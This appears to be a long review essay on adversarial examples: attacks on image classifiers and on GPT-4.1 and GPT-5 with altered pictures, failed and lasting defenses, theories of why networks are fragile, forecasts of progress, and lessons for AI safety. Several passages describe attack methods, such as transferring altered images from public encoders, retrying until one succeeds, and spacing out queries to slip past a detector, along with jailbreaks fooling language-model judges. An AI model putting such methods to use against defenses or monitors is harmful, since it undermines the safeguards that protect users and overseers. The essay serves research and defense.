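| Size of model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 69.0% | 32.9% |
| Mini | 68.6% | 47.4% |

The newer models clearly resist this attack better. But the examples were built on an older open model, ALBEF, so part of the drop could be only because GPT-5 has less in common with ALBEF than GPT-4.1 did.

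The best evidence that a deliberate defense can help comes from *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026). They tested LLaVA, an open model, and mostly gave the attacker its weights. Earlier defenses had retrained the image encoder to resist attacks while keeping its embeddings close to the originals so that an existing language model could still use them, which limits how robust the encoder can become. Malik and colleagues instead took encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially on huge collections of captioned pictures, and trained the rest of the model around them. Under strong attack, accuracy on questions about pictures was 11.7% higher than with the earlier defenses. Further adversarial training of the combined model added 4.3%.

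They also tried randomly changing the picture just before the model reads it. This raised an ordinary model's performance under attack from almost nothing to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on unaltered pictures. But their attacker knew only the model's weights, not that the picture would be changed. Random resizing and padding had also looked effective until Athalye and colleagues designed an attack for it, so the new defense needs to be tested against an attack designed for it before anyone relies on it.

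### Why classifier defenses are seldom used here

One reason is the cost of adversarial training, which takes several times the compute of ordinary training. Rando and colleagues point out that a single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Adding some adversarial training to a finished model would cost less, but when Malik and colleagues tried this on an ordinary model, its accuracy fell both with and without an attack. The encoder has to be robust first, which requires adversarial training on web-scale data and then training the rest of the model to work with the new encoder.

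The loss of clean accuracy also matters more for a commercial product than for a benchmark entry. A developer who accepted the loss seen in robust classifiers would give every user worse answers to resist an attack that few users will meet, and the protection would work mainly against the kind of change used in training. Certified defenses have even greater drawbacks, because randomized smoothing has to classify many noisy copies of each picture and still covers only very small changes.

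Adversarial training also needs a correct label, y, whose loss it can raise and then lower, but a vision-language model often has no single correct label. "A dog runs along the shore" and "a brown Labrador by the sea" may both describe the same photograph. Malik and colleagues chose one reference answer and measured how probable the model found it. An attack on that measure can succeed partly by making the model prefer another correct wording, and training against it then teaches the model little of use. Smoothing has a similar problem because it takes a majority vote among the model's answers to noisy copies of the image. If those copies produce thousands of differently worded answers, none may have a majority even when all of them are right. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem, but they are a small part of what people ask.

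An attacker could get past even a good defense by trying repeatedly. If a model resists 95% of altered images and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance that at least one works. The attacker can test them privately and post only the one that works. Zhang and colleagues expect models to remain vulnerable in the near future. They would prefer to change the systems around the models, for example by having answers state how the model interpreted the picture, proving cryptographically which camera took a photograph, and displaying models' verdicts less prominently on social media.

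### Are the newer problems harder?

Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers studying attacks had left a simple problem unsolved and moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They were writing mostly about language models and text.

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the change is within the budget and the label is wrong. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer forbids, has no such test, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Jailbreaks have no natural budget either. Researchers limited changes to images because replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack, but no prompt should get a model to produce dangerous instructions. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model. Machine unlearning has likewise become less precisely defined. It began as the task of removing the influence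 of one training example, for which exact solutions exist, and now often means removing all knowledge of a subject such as bioweapons while keeping the rest of biology.

These problems are harder to solve because programs have much more trouble finding attacks in text than in images. A program can shift a color value slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, but it can only replace a word with a different word. Automatic searches over prompts do little better than random search, and people still find stronger attacks than programs do. Adversarial training needs an automatic attack close to the worst case, and without one, developers mostly train on attacks they have already seen. Certifying that a model is harmless would require a precise definition of harmlessness, which nobody has written.

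To evaluate attacks and defenses, researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful. These judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, and attackers can fool them too. A defense that filters answers with a similar judge may get a nearly perfect score without being secure. A model that refuses every request may also get a nearly perfect score, so a test must measure usefulness too. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

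Altered images fall somewhere between the old problem and the new ones. The attacker can still change the image only within a set budget, and can still use gradients to find those changes. The only difference is that the model's answers are now hard to score, and Zhang and colleagues used a language model to decide which replies about the historical photographs counted as successes. The part of the argument about evaluation therefore applies fully to altered images, but the rest applies much less.

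Rando and colleagues record four opposing views, one of which is that the field is right to drop an artificial exercise and work on real security. They accept that real attacks are worth demonstrating when the harm is clear, but they doubt that researchers who can't solve a carefully limited problem will solve a vague one. Carlini, one of Rando's co-authors, has suggested that the limited problem was itself badly chosen. According to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025), he thinks that giving attackers white-box access may have made the image problem "too difficult to solve", and that securing language models may be harder still. In the 2026 tests, attackers without that access still fooled every commercial model tested, which suggests that secrecy alone would not have been enough.

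Some argue that jailbreaks are easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, whereas a classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, and that methods for detecting forbidden behavior inside a model have failed in much the same way as early detectors of adversarial images. Others think that several layers of imperfect safeguards may be enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users, but object that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complicated and secret.

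The last view is that newer models are already harder to attack, which the GPT-5 figures would support. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be true of typical attacks, but say it is hardly true of the worst case, which is what counts in security. The 2026 version of their paper keeps this concession, so its blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, overstates what the text claims. Their position on the worst case gained support in October 2025, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defenses for language models had failed under adaptive attack, as earlier defenses had.

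## Why the fixes failed or came slowly

Most of the defenses in this table failed within two years. The figures are accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 unless the table gives another measure.

| Defense | Idea | Claimed result | Result after attack | Time to the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Train on another network's probabilities | 0.45% of attacks succeed (MNIST) | 96.4% succeed | 8 months |
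| Thermometer encoding | Turn color values into rows of digits | 50% | 0% | 3 days after acceptance |
| Random resizing and padding | Make the input unpredictable | 32.8% (ImageNet) | 0% | 3 days after acceptance |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switch off random neurons | Tested only with one-step attacks | 0.1% | About 2 years |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Pass on only the largest values | 50.0% | 0.16% | Under 2 years |
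| Error-correcting codes | Give each class a string of bits | 57% | Under 5% | Under 2 years |
| DiffPure | Add noise, then remove it | Up to 5.44 points above adversarial training | Attack reported successful | About 1 year |
| Sabre | Filter out adversarial noise | 94% | 0% | Same year |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | Combine resolutions and layers | High robustness | Most of it gone | Under 5 months |
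| Adversarial training (Mądry) | Train on attacked images | 47.0% | 44.0% | Unbroken since 2017 |
| Randomized smoothing (Cohen) | Take a vote over noisy copies | 49% certified (ImageNet, ℓ2 0.5) | An attack cannot lower it | Protected by a proof |

The last column mostly reflects how soon someone tried to break each defense. Stochastic activation pruning took two years to break only because the 2018 attack targeted an incorrect implementation of it. The two defenses that remain unbroken change what the network learns or prove something about its answers, whereas most of the others left the network fragile and made adversarial examples harder to find.

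### A weak attack looks like a strong defense

A designer has to rule out every permitted change to an image to show that a classifier is robust, while an attacker needs to find only one that works. When an attack fails, the accuracy figure doesn't show whether no adversarial example exists or the attacker searched badly.

The people who build a defense are best placed to find attacks that break it, but they have little reason to look. Carlini pointed out in 2020 that someone who has spent six months building a defense gains nothing by breaking it, since conferences rarely publish negative results. Reviewers cannot fully make up for this, because each of the three main machine-learning conferences was then receiving 50 to 100 defense papers at a time, and few reviewers knew how to check them. Even if reviewers caught 95% of the flawed papers, five out of a hundred would get through.

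In early 2019, Carlini and many collaborators published a long guide to evaluating defenses, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which covered topics from general principles to the settings of particular attacks. By 2020 nearly every defense paper included an adaptive attack, although this shift had begun before the guide appeared. Yet all thirteen defenses tested in 2020 still proved less robust than claimed. Designers had adopted the recommended procedure, but they could satisfy it with a halfhearted attempt at an adaptive attack, which tests little. Four years later, the Sabre paper still reported an accuracy that was impossible at the perturbation budget it used.

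In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini said that researchers had become very good at evaluating defenses "if you try hard". He compared the field with symmetric-key cryptography, which protects messages with a shared secret key. He said cryptographers had arrived at AES, a cipher he called "basically perfect", in under six years, while researchers in his own field kept publishing defenses that undergraduates could break.

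Cryptographers face the same asymmetry, since one successful attack ruins a cipher, so the asymmetry can't be the whole explanation. A likely difference is that cryptographers can choose any scrambling function, whereas a classifier has to agree with human judgments that nobody can write down as a formula.

### Whether the tests are too strict

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that defense work has stalled because reviewers expect a defense to be nearly perfect against an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited attempts, but accept attack papers with implausible assumptions. They examine a 2023 attack on a system that detects suspicious access to hospital records. Even the more modest version required the attacker to know roughly 24,700 of a week's 82,500 access requests. The average doctor sees 20 patients a day, so an attacker with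 that caseload would know of about 140 after working all seven days.

Carlini thinks reviewers accept too many bad defenses. Eykholt and colleagues think reviewers reject too many useful ones, and Carlini also complained that conferences reject good papers whose defenses work only against a restricted attacker. Both problems can exist at once, because if a paper has to claim protection against every attacker, honest designers will struggle to publish and most accepted papers will be wrong.

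Eykholt and colleagues prefer to protect the system around the model. An attacker usually has to send a service many nearly identical pictures while searching for one that works, and the service can watch for them. The researchers attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network 100 times with each of two methods. Without monitoring, every attack succeeded, after an average of 21 queries for PGD and 72 for Square Attack. A detector that compared each query with the previous 50 caught 93 of the PGD attacks and 87 of the Square attacks before they succeeded. Sending 35 harmless pictures between attack rounds raised PGD's successes from 7 to 25. Longer gaps let PGD succeed almost every time, but the attacks took more time and queries.

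Detecting suspicious series of queries could help a service whose model is secret, but it does nothing against an attacker who has the weights and can search for adversarial examples on a private computer. The altered pictures that fooled commercial chatbots in 2026 were also made using public encoders, so there was no such series to detect. Eykholt and colleagues concede that a robust model is necessary once the attacker has a finished example.

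"Stalled" is also too strong for CIFAR-10, where adversarial training kept improving until at least 2024. This improvement does fit their remark that only additional training has helped.

### Useful features that people overlook

Better testing would have exposed the failed defenses sooner, but it would not have made any classifier robust. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain the underlying fragility by what classifiers learn from their training data. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry something looks. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

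E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the attacker has made the most damaging permitted change δ:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, fragile or not. To find out whether fragile features really carry information about the classes, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that appear to have the wrong labels:

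1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose another class, such as "cat".
2. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network labeled it "cat".
3. They stored the altered image with the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network only on images made this way and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
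|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same wrong class for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most striking result is the new network's score of 43.7% in the last row. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns to recognize dogs by their visible shape will call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The new network must therefore have learned from the faint alterations, and what it learned also helped it classify real photographs.

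In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network responds to. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way, with no attacks, was substantially robust.

This theory fits the cases well. Distillation, thermometer encoding and random resizing did not penalize the network for using fragile features, so an attacker only had to get around the obstacle. Adversarial training does penalize it, which would explain both why the method works and why it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. If the theory is right, adversarial examples should transfer between networks that have learned the same fragile features, and Ilyas and colleagues also found evidence of this. Of five network designs, those that learned more from the mislabeled pictures were fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

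According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several groups that doubted these results later replicated and extended them. Researchers still disagree about how much the results explain. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful, so some examples are "bugs". Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same objection to treating fragile features as a full explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features should be called useful at all, and proposes judging them by whether they help under several kinds of training.

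### Data, accuracy and network size

Other researchers have proved limits on what any classifier can do, each for a simplified version of the problem. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues study two classes whose examples form round clouds centered on opposite points, θ and −θ, in d dimensions. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and each coordinate of an example also has random noise with variance σ² proportional to √d.

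A simple way to learn is to average n examples, after flipping the sign of those from the second class, and use the result as the weights. One example is enough for an error rate below 1%, because the random noise mostly cancels when the classifier adds up all d coordinates. An attacker can make the noise in the weights add up instead:

- A typical image has a score of about d.
- Averaging leaves noise of about σ/√n in each weight.
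- By moving each coordinate by ε in the worst direction, the attacker can use this noise to shift the score by about ε · d · σ/√n.
- The shift stays below d only if n is greater than about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better than this in their model. Robust learning is still possible there, but for a fixed ε it needs more examples than ordinary learning, by a factor that grows roughly as √d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, √d is about 55, but the theorem leaves the constants open, so this is not a prediction for real data.

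The prediction has held up well. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all its CIFAR-10 training images under attack, but only 47% of test images. The later gains came largely from additional images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) showed why these need not have labels. Part of the task is to give the same answer before and after a small change, and a network can be trained to do that on any image. But more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models in some settings, according to a proof cited in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), and the scaling study of 2024 predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images.

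Schmidt and colleagues also explain why MNIST misled so many designers. In their second model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, so rounding each value undoes any small change, and robust learning needs no extra data. Nearly all MNIST pixels are likewise black or white, and adding a rounding step to an ordinary network gave almost the best robustness then known on MNIST at a budget of 0.1. Most pixels in a color photograph have intermediate values, which a small change can push across the rounding threshold.

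*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) proved that even unlimited data may not make a classifier both accurate and robust. In the paper's model, one strong feature equals the label (+1 or −1) in, say, 95% of cases, while thousands of weak features each lean only slightly towards it. With 3,072 weak features that lean by 0.054 against noise of size 1, their average gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.108 reverses the lean, and the average is then almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under this attack. The theorem applies to every classifier. With these numbers, a classifier that has an error rate of δ on clean data has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack, so one with 99% clean accuracy can be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

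That impossibility result is valid, but it assumes that the best accuracy depends on features an attacker can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar data for which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training fails to find it. Real images seem to lie between these cases. Robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images, but better data has narrowed the gap.

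Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask how large a smooth network has to be. They assume that the training labels contain some random noise and that the network fits them more closely than the true pattern alone would allow. For n images with d values each and a network with p adjustable weights, they prove that the output's maximum rate of change, L, must satisfy roughly

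L ≥ √(nd/p)

The proof starts from the fact that, in high dimensions, a smooth function gives nearly the same output on most inputs. The chance that any one such function fits n random labels is therefore only about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p different functions, so one of them can fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L². About n weights can be enough to fit the labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. The true requirement may be much lower, because photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

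The result gives a reason for robust networks to be large, but size alone doesn't make a network robust. Ordinary networks with hundreds of millions of weights still fail on every attacked image. Size was probably not the main obstacle on CIFAR-10, since Bartoldson and colleagues beat an earlier record with a much smaller network.

### The geometry of high dimensions

Shafahi and colleagues (2019) consider the most pessimistic possibility in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* They treat an image as a point in a cube with one dimension per color value, and use the fact that in high dimensions almost every point lies close to the edge of any large region.

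Suppose a classifier answers "bright" when the average of all color values is above one half, and "dark" otherwise. For random points in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, the typical ℓ2 distance to the boundary is about 0.29, while two random points are about 22.6 apart. Adding dimensions moves random points farther apart but not farther from the boundary. Other ways of dividing the cube do little better. If a classifier splits it into ten equal regions, at most about 6% of all points can be more than 0.5 from a point that gets a different answer.

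Photographs do not fill the cube evenly, so this does not settle the matter. The certified defenses provide direct evidence of this. Smoothing with a diffusion model certifies 65.5% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 0.5, more than ten times that limit. The theorem also covers images concentrated in part of the cube, but its guarantee weakens as they become more concentrated, and it may guarantee nothing for real photographs.

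Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, move the problem from the images to the classifier. (Fort had earlier co-designed Ensemble Everything Everywhere.) For each class, they consider all the inputs that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. They sample this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio:

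d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here each λ is the variance in one direction. A set of images with equal variance in ten directions and none in the others scores 10. CIFAR-10 photographs of one class score about 10, while an ordinary network's region for that class scores about 3,060 out of 3,072. Most of the images that the network confidently classifies as cats look like static to a person. In a simplified model, Salvatore and colleagues calculate that the squared distance from a random image to such a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region grows from a few dimensions to all of them, so every image is close to one that the network classifies as a cat.

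They tested 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust. In the most robust networks, samples from a few of the narrowest regions looked like horses, dogs or deer. CLIP, a public image encoder, had regions of more than 135,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, and its region for a string of gibberish was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

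These correlations do not show that large regions cause the fragility. The sampling method may also account for part of the result. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to random noise, the samples are still nearly random noise, which varies in every direction. A short distance to the region would by itself produce a high measured dimension, so the two measurements are not independent. The comparison with humans uses photographs rather than tests with people, who also recognize cats in drawings and through static.

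### Superposition

A more recent theory is that adversarial examples arise from the way networks store features. A layer with 20 outputs can give 20 features a direction each without overlap. Networks often represent many more by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This works on normal images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If a target feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each, raising all of those by 0.1 shifts the target by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5.

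Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units, more superposition made the network easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, so they trained a second model to split each layer's output into separate features and reconstruct the output from them. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could not change superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness would change too.

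*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of the theory. In its artificial task, all 1,000 attacks failed on a network with enough room for every class. Attacks succeeded when there was less room, and the changes PGD found closely matched the theory's predictions. Adversarial examples transferred between networks 98% of the time when the training data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features, and 5% of the time when it left the arrangement free.

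They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. On CIFAR-10, when that layer had two dimensions, the overlap between class directions strongly predicted how an attack would affect the other classes (a correlation of 0.89). When it had ten, one for each class, the overlap hardly predicted the effect at all (0.16). Some common training settings cause a wide layer to effectively use only a few dimensions, and the correlation then rises to 0.79.

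The evidence therefore supports superposition as one cause of adversarial examples, but not as the only one. Stevinson and colleagues make only this narrower claim, and their image tests cover just the final layer. If Gorton and Lewis are right about the importance of superposition, a robust network must give it up and so can store fewer features. That would fit the large size and lower clean accuracy of robust networks.

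### The comparison with human vision

People correctly label most CIFAR-10 images that fool the best networks, so the visible information is usually enough to give the right answer. This is evidence against treating the accuracy trade-off or the geometry of high dimensions as a law about real photographs. However, those images were altered to fool networks, not people, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes an experiment in which altered images did fool people who saw them only briefly. In another experiment, people shown adversarial images guessed the computer's labels at rates well above chance, so the patterns that networks respond to are not always meaningless to people.

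The data theory is easier to reconcile with human vision. A child awake 12 hours a day has had nearly 160 million seconds of visual experience by age ten, almost all of it unlabeled. Much of it shows the same objects moving and turning in changing light, which may teach the kind of stability that Zhai and colleagues obtained from unlabeled pictures. The analogy is plausible, but it doesn't show that the same amount of video would make a network robust.

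*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested the idea that networks are harder to fool if they see more as people do. It compared 144 models on 105 tests, many of which measure how closely a model matches brain recordings or human behavior. Average similarity to human behavior explained only 6% of the differences in robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25/255, and almost none at 1/255. Some individual tests predicted robustness much better, especially those that measure how a model responds to texture. Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven models designed to imitate part of the visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run properly on their altered or masked gradients. Earlier work had reported that these models were unusually robust, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that they only seemed so because the attacks were weak.

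## How long the repair has taken, and what that implies for other known problems

Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper in December 2013, so by October 2026 researchers had known about adversarial examples in deep networks for almost thirteen years. The repair had reached these stages:

| Stage | Year | Time since December 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| A defense that later attacks barely weakened (Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training) | 2017 | 3½ years |
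| Useful proofs for small networks (Wong and Kolter) | 2017 | About 4 years |
| Proofs for about half of ImageNet pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 (Cohen and colleagues) | 2019 | About 5 years |
| 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 2023 | About 9 years |
| 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Claimed in 2024, disputed | 10 to 11 years, if the claim is right |
| Robust accuracy equal to people's, about 90% | Not reached | Almost 13 years so far |

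The delays depend on the starting date. Counting from the spam filters of 2004 would add ten years to each, and counting from defensive distillation in 2015 would subtract two. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested the idea behind the first lasting defense in their original paper, so researchers spent the three and a half years making it work.

Progress on CIFAR-10 slowed after 2020. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2020, the record for robust accuracy rose from 44.0% to 65.9%, or about 7.3 percentage points a year. Over the next four years it rose by about 2 points a year. At that rate it would reach 90% in about 2033, about twenty years after the discovery. That is probably optimistic unless someone finds a better method, because Bartoldson and colleagues found in a scaling study that each further point takes more computation than the last.

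Many forecasters expected a solution sooner. In 2019, Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, asked *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* An unrestricted adversary does not have to keep the change small, so this problem is harder than the one on CIFAR-10. In August 2025, the median answer of 78 forecasters was 21 September 2026. That date has passed, and altered pictures still fool leading commercial models. But the forecasters' combined estimate also gave a 25% chance to dates before 18 August 2024, which was already a year in the past. Some forecasters had evidently stopped updating their answers, so the median partly reflects older, more optimistic answers.

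### Papers written and accuracy gained

The slowdown happened despite a large amount of research. Carlini kept a list of papers on adversarial examples, and his reading guide (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019, gave the list's length as "1000+". The list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation of the list. It therefore grew by roughly 12,000 papers in under six years, or about 170 a month.

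The CIFAR-10 record was 59.5% at the end of 2019, after the first thousand or so papers, and rose 14 points while the next 12,000 were published. These figures understate the field's productivity, because most of the papers were not attempts to raise the record. In the search for AutoAdvExBench, only about one in six relevant papers looked like a possible defense. The later points were also harder to gain. If the target is human accuracy of 90%, the record was 30 points short in 2019 and 16 points short in 2024, so researchers closed nearly half of the remaining gap.

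Carlini was more pessimistic in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He presented his own field as a cautionary tale to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend. He showed a plot of the best CIFAR-10 accuracy over time. Up to 2020, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line, which had made him fairly optimistic. If that trend had continued, it would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk. Instead, he said, "We plateaued." That is too strong, since the record rose by eight points in four years, but he was right that the earlier trend had ended.

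Carlini was most surprised by how easy the problem should have been to study. Someone looking for bugs in a compiled C++ program has to search for them one by one. With a neural network, an attacker can compute which way to change the input, so a program can find the errors automatically. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defense for an image classifier worked. He and his colleagues had written about 50 pages on how to run such tests.

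Carlini then broke a defense in front of the audience. It was almost certainly Sabre, because it had appeared that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The inventors' code measured 92% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 100% on a sample of attacked ones. The attack was supposed to raise the classifier's loss but was making it more accurate. Carlini changed one character so that the attack would lower the loss instead, and accuracy fell to 5%. If reviewers at a leading conference could miss this error in the problem that researchers understand best, he saw little hope that they would catch false claims about language models, which are much harder to test.

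### A forecasting contest

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest that allows a rough comparison between progress in robustness and progress in the rest of AI. His research group paid Hypermind, a forecasting company, to collect predictions of the best result any system would achieve on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects, and Something Something v2 tests the recognition of actions in videos. The fourth measures robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

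Between 60 and 70 people took part. They gave a probability distribution for each answer, and Hypermind paid them according to how much probability they had put near the true result. The prize money was $5,000 per benchmark over the four years, which comes to about $20 per person for each question. These were the middle forecasts and the results for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
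| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robust accuracy was the only benchmark on which systems did worse than forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that AI systems were becoming more capable faster than they were becoming safer. The 66.6% result matches the accuracy of a network that Rebuffi's team built in 2021, so the record had not improved since then.

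The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% probability range. The robustness result was 3.8 points below the forecast, but at a level the forecasters had considered possible. Mathematics and exam results therefore improved much faster than expected, while the contest gave only weak evidence that robustness improved more slowly than expected.

The MATH result also depended heavily on timing. Google released its Minerva model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, on the day the forecasts were due to be scored. Had Google released it a day later, the contest would have recorded a score below the forecast of 12.7%, and progress on MATH, like progress on robustness, would have been disappointing.

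The forecasters had expected MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. By June 2023 the record was already 69.6%, according to Steinhardt's follow-up, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, which put it well above the forecast for 2025. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% on MMLU by the same date, again far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters had predicted, even though many of them had updated their forecasts the previous summer. The follow-up doesn't score the robustness forecasts, but the CIFAR-10 leaderboard shows that the record passed 70.4% during 2023. The forecasters therefore expected robustness to improve between six and eighteen months sooner than it did, and they underestimated progress in mathematics by more than two years.

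Steinhardt's analysis of why the scores rose suggests a reason for the difference. GPT-4 set the MMLU record without any training aimed at that test. OpenAI had built a larger and better general-purpose model, and its exam results improved along with its other abilities. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 gained little from such general progress, apart from better image generators that supplied training data, and each new record required a network trained specifically to resist attacks.

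Four benchmarks are too few to support a general rule about capabilities and safety, especially when only one of them concerns safety. Percentage points also aren't comparable across the benchmarks, because MATH started near zero, whereas the robustness record was already within about 25 points of human accuracy. How surprising the results were also depends on the forecasters. In July 2022, when anyone who had seen Minerva could expect rapid progress, Steinhardt made his own predictions for the following June, and both results fell comfortably within his range.

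### From early notice to repair

Some people find it reassuring that AI is improving gradually. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI systems improve step by step, so a flaw that would be dangerous in a very powerful system appears first in weaker ones.
2. Researchers notice the flaw while it still does little harm.
3. They repair it before anyone builds a system in which it could do great harm.

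Adversarial examples fit the first two premises well. Researchers found them a year after AlexNet, when few products relied on deep networks, and thousands of people began to study them. The third premise is that repair takes less time than the danger takes to grow, but the flaw moved from laboratory demonstrations into widely used products before anyone had repaired it. By 2026 people were asking chatbots whether a mushroom was safe to eat or a medicine was safe in pregnancy, and altered pictures could make the chatbots give dangerous answers.

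*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) listed robustness as one of four safety problems ready for research. Adversarial examples had been known for eight years by then, which suggests that early notice had not been enough to get them fixed.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR.AI, challenges what it says safety researchers have often assumed, that systems would naturally become robust as they became more capable and general. This assumption has some support. Training image classifiers on large, general datasets before the main task does make them more robust, and many current errors may reflect how little the systems understand. If so, better systems would need less repair.

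The essay's main evidence against this comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a Go program, plays far better than any human. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent to beat it, using less than 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of games against a superhuman version. KataGo chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Searching about 2,000 positions per move is enough to make it strongly superhuman, but a later version of the opponent still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million. A human player on the team learned the opponent's strategy and used it to beat another strong program.

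The Go result shows that a system can outperform people in ordinary use and still fail against an opponent who has studied it, so greater ability alone may not repair the flaw. Go has fixed rules, and the result may not carry over to image recognition or language. But designers already train Go programs against opponents that try to win, which should make the programs unusually hard to exploit.

The essay identifies a real advantage of gradual progress. If robustness improves along with other abilities, the worst failures will happen while people can still check a system's work themselves. They would then have a chance of noticing an exploit, though they could still miss subtle or rare failures. The essay concludes that people who expect very powerful AI to be many decades away have reason to be hopeful, but those who expect it soon should doubt that researchers will solve robustness in the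 next decade after achieving so little in the last one.

Carlini advised his audience to choose problems that can be solved without first solving adversarial examples, because their problem was harder than his and they perhaps had less time. He told them "you're going to lose" if their problem contained all of his.

### Few attackers and weak incentives

One objection is that nobody urgently needed the repair. Carlini told his audience that his standard example, altering a picture of a cat so that a classifier labels it guacamole, was not a real threat and that no one was going to do it. FAR.AI's essay notes that flaws in AI systems mostly aren't costing people large sums of money. Companies had little reason to pay for a solution, and academics could publish papers whether or not their defenses worked.

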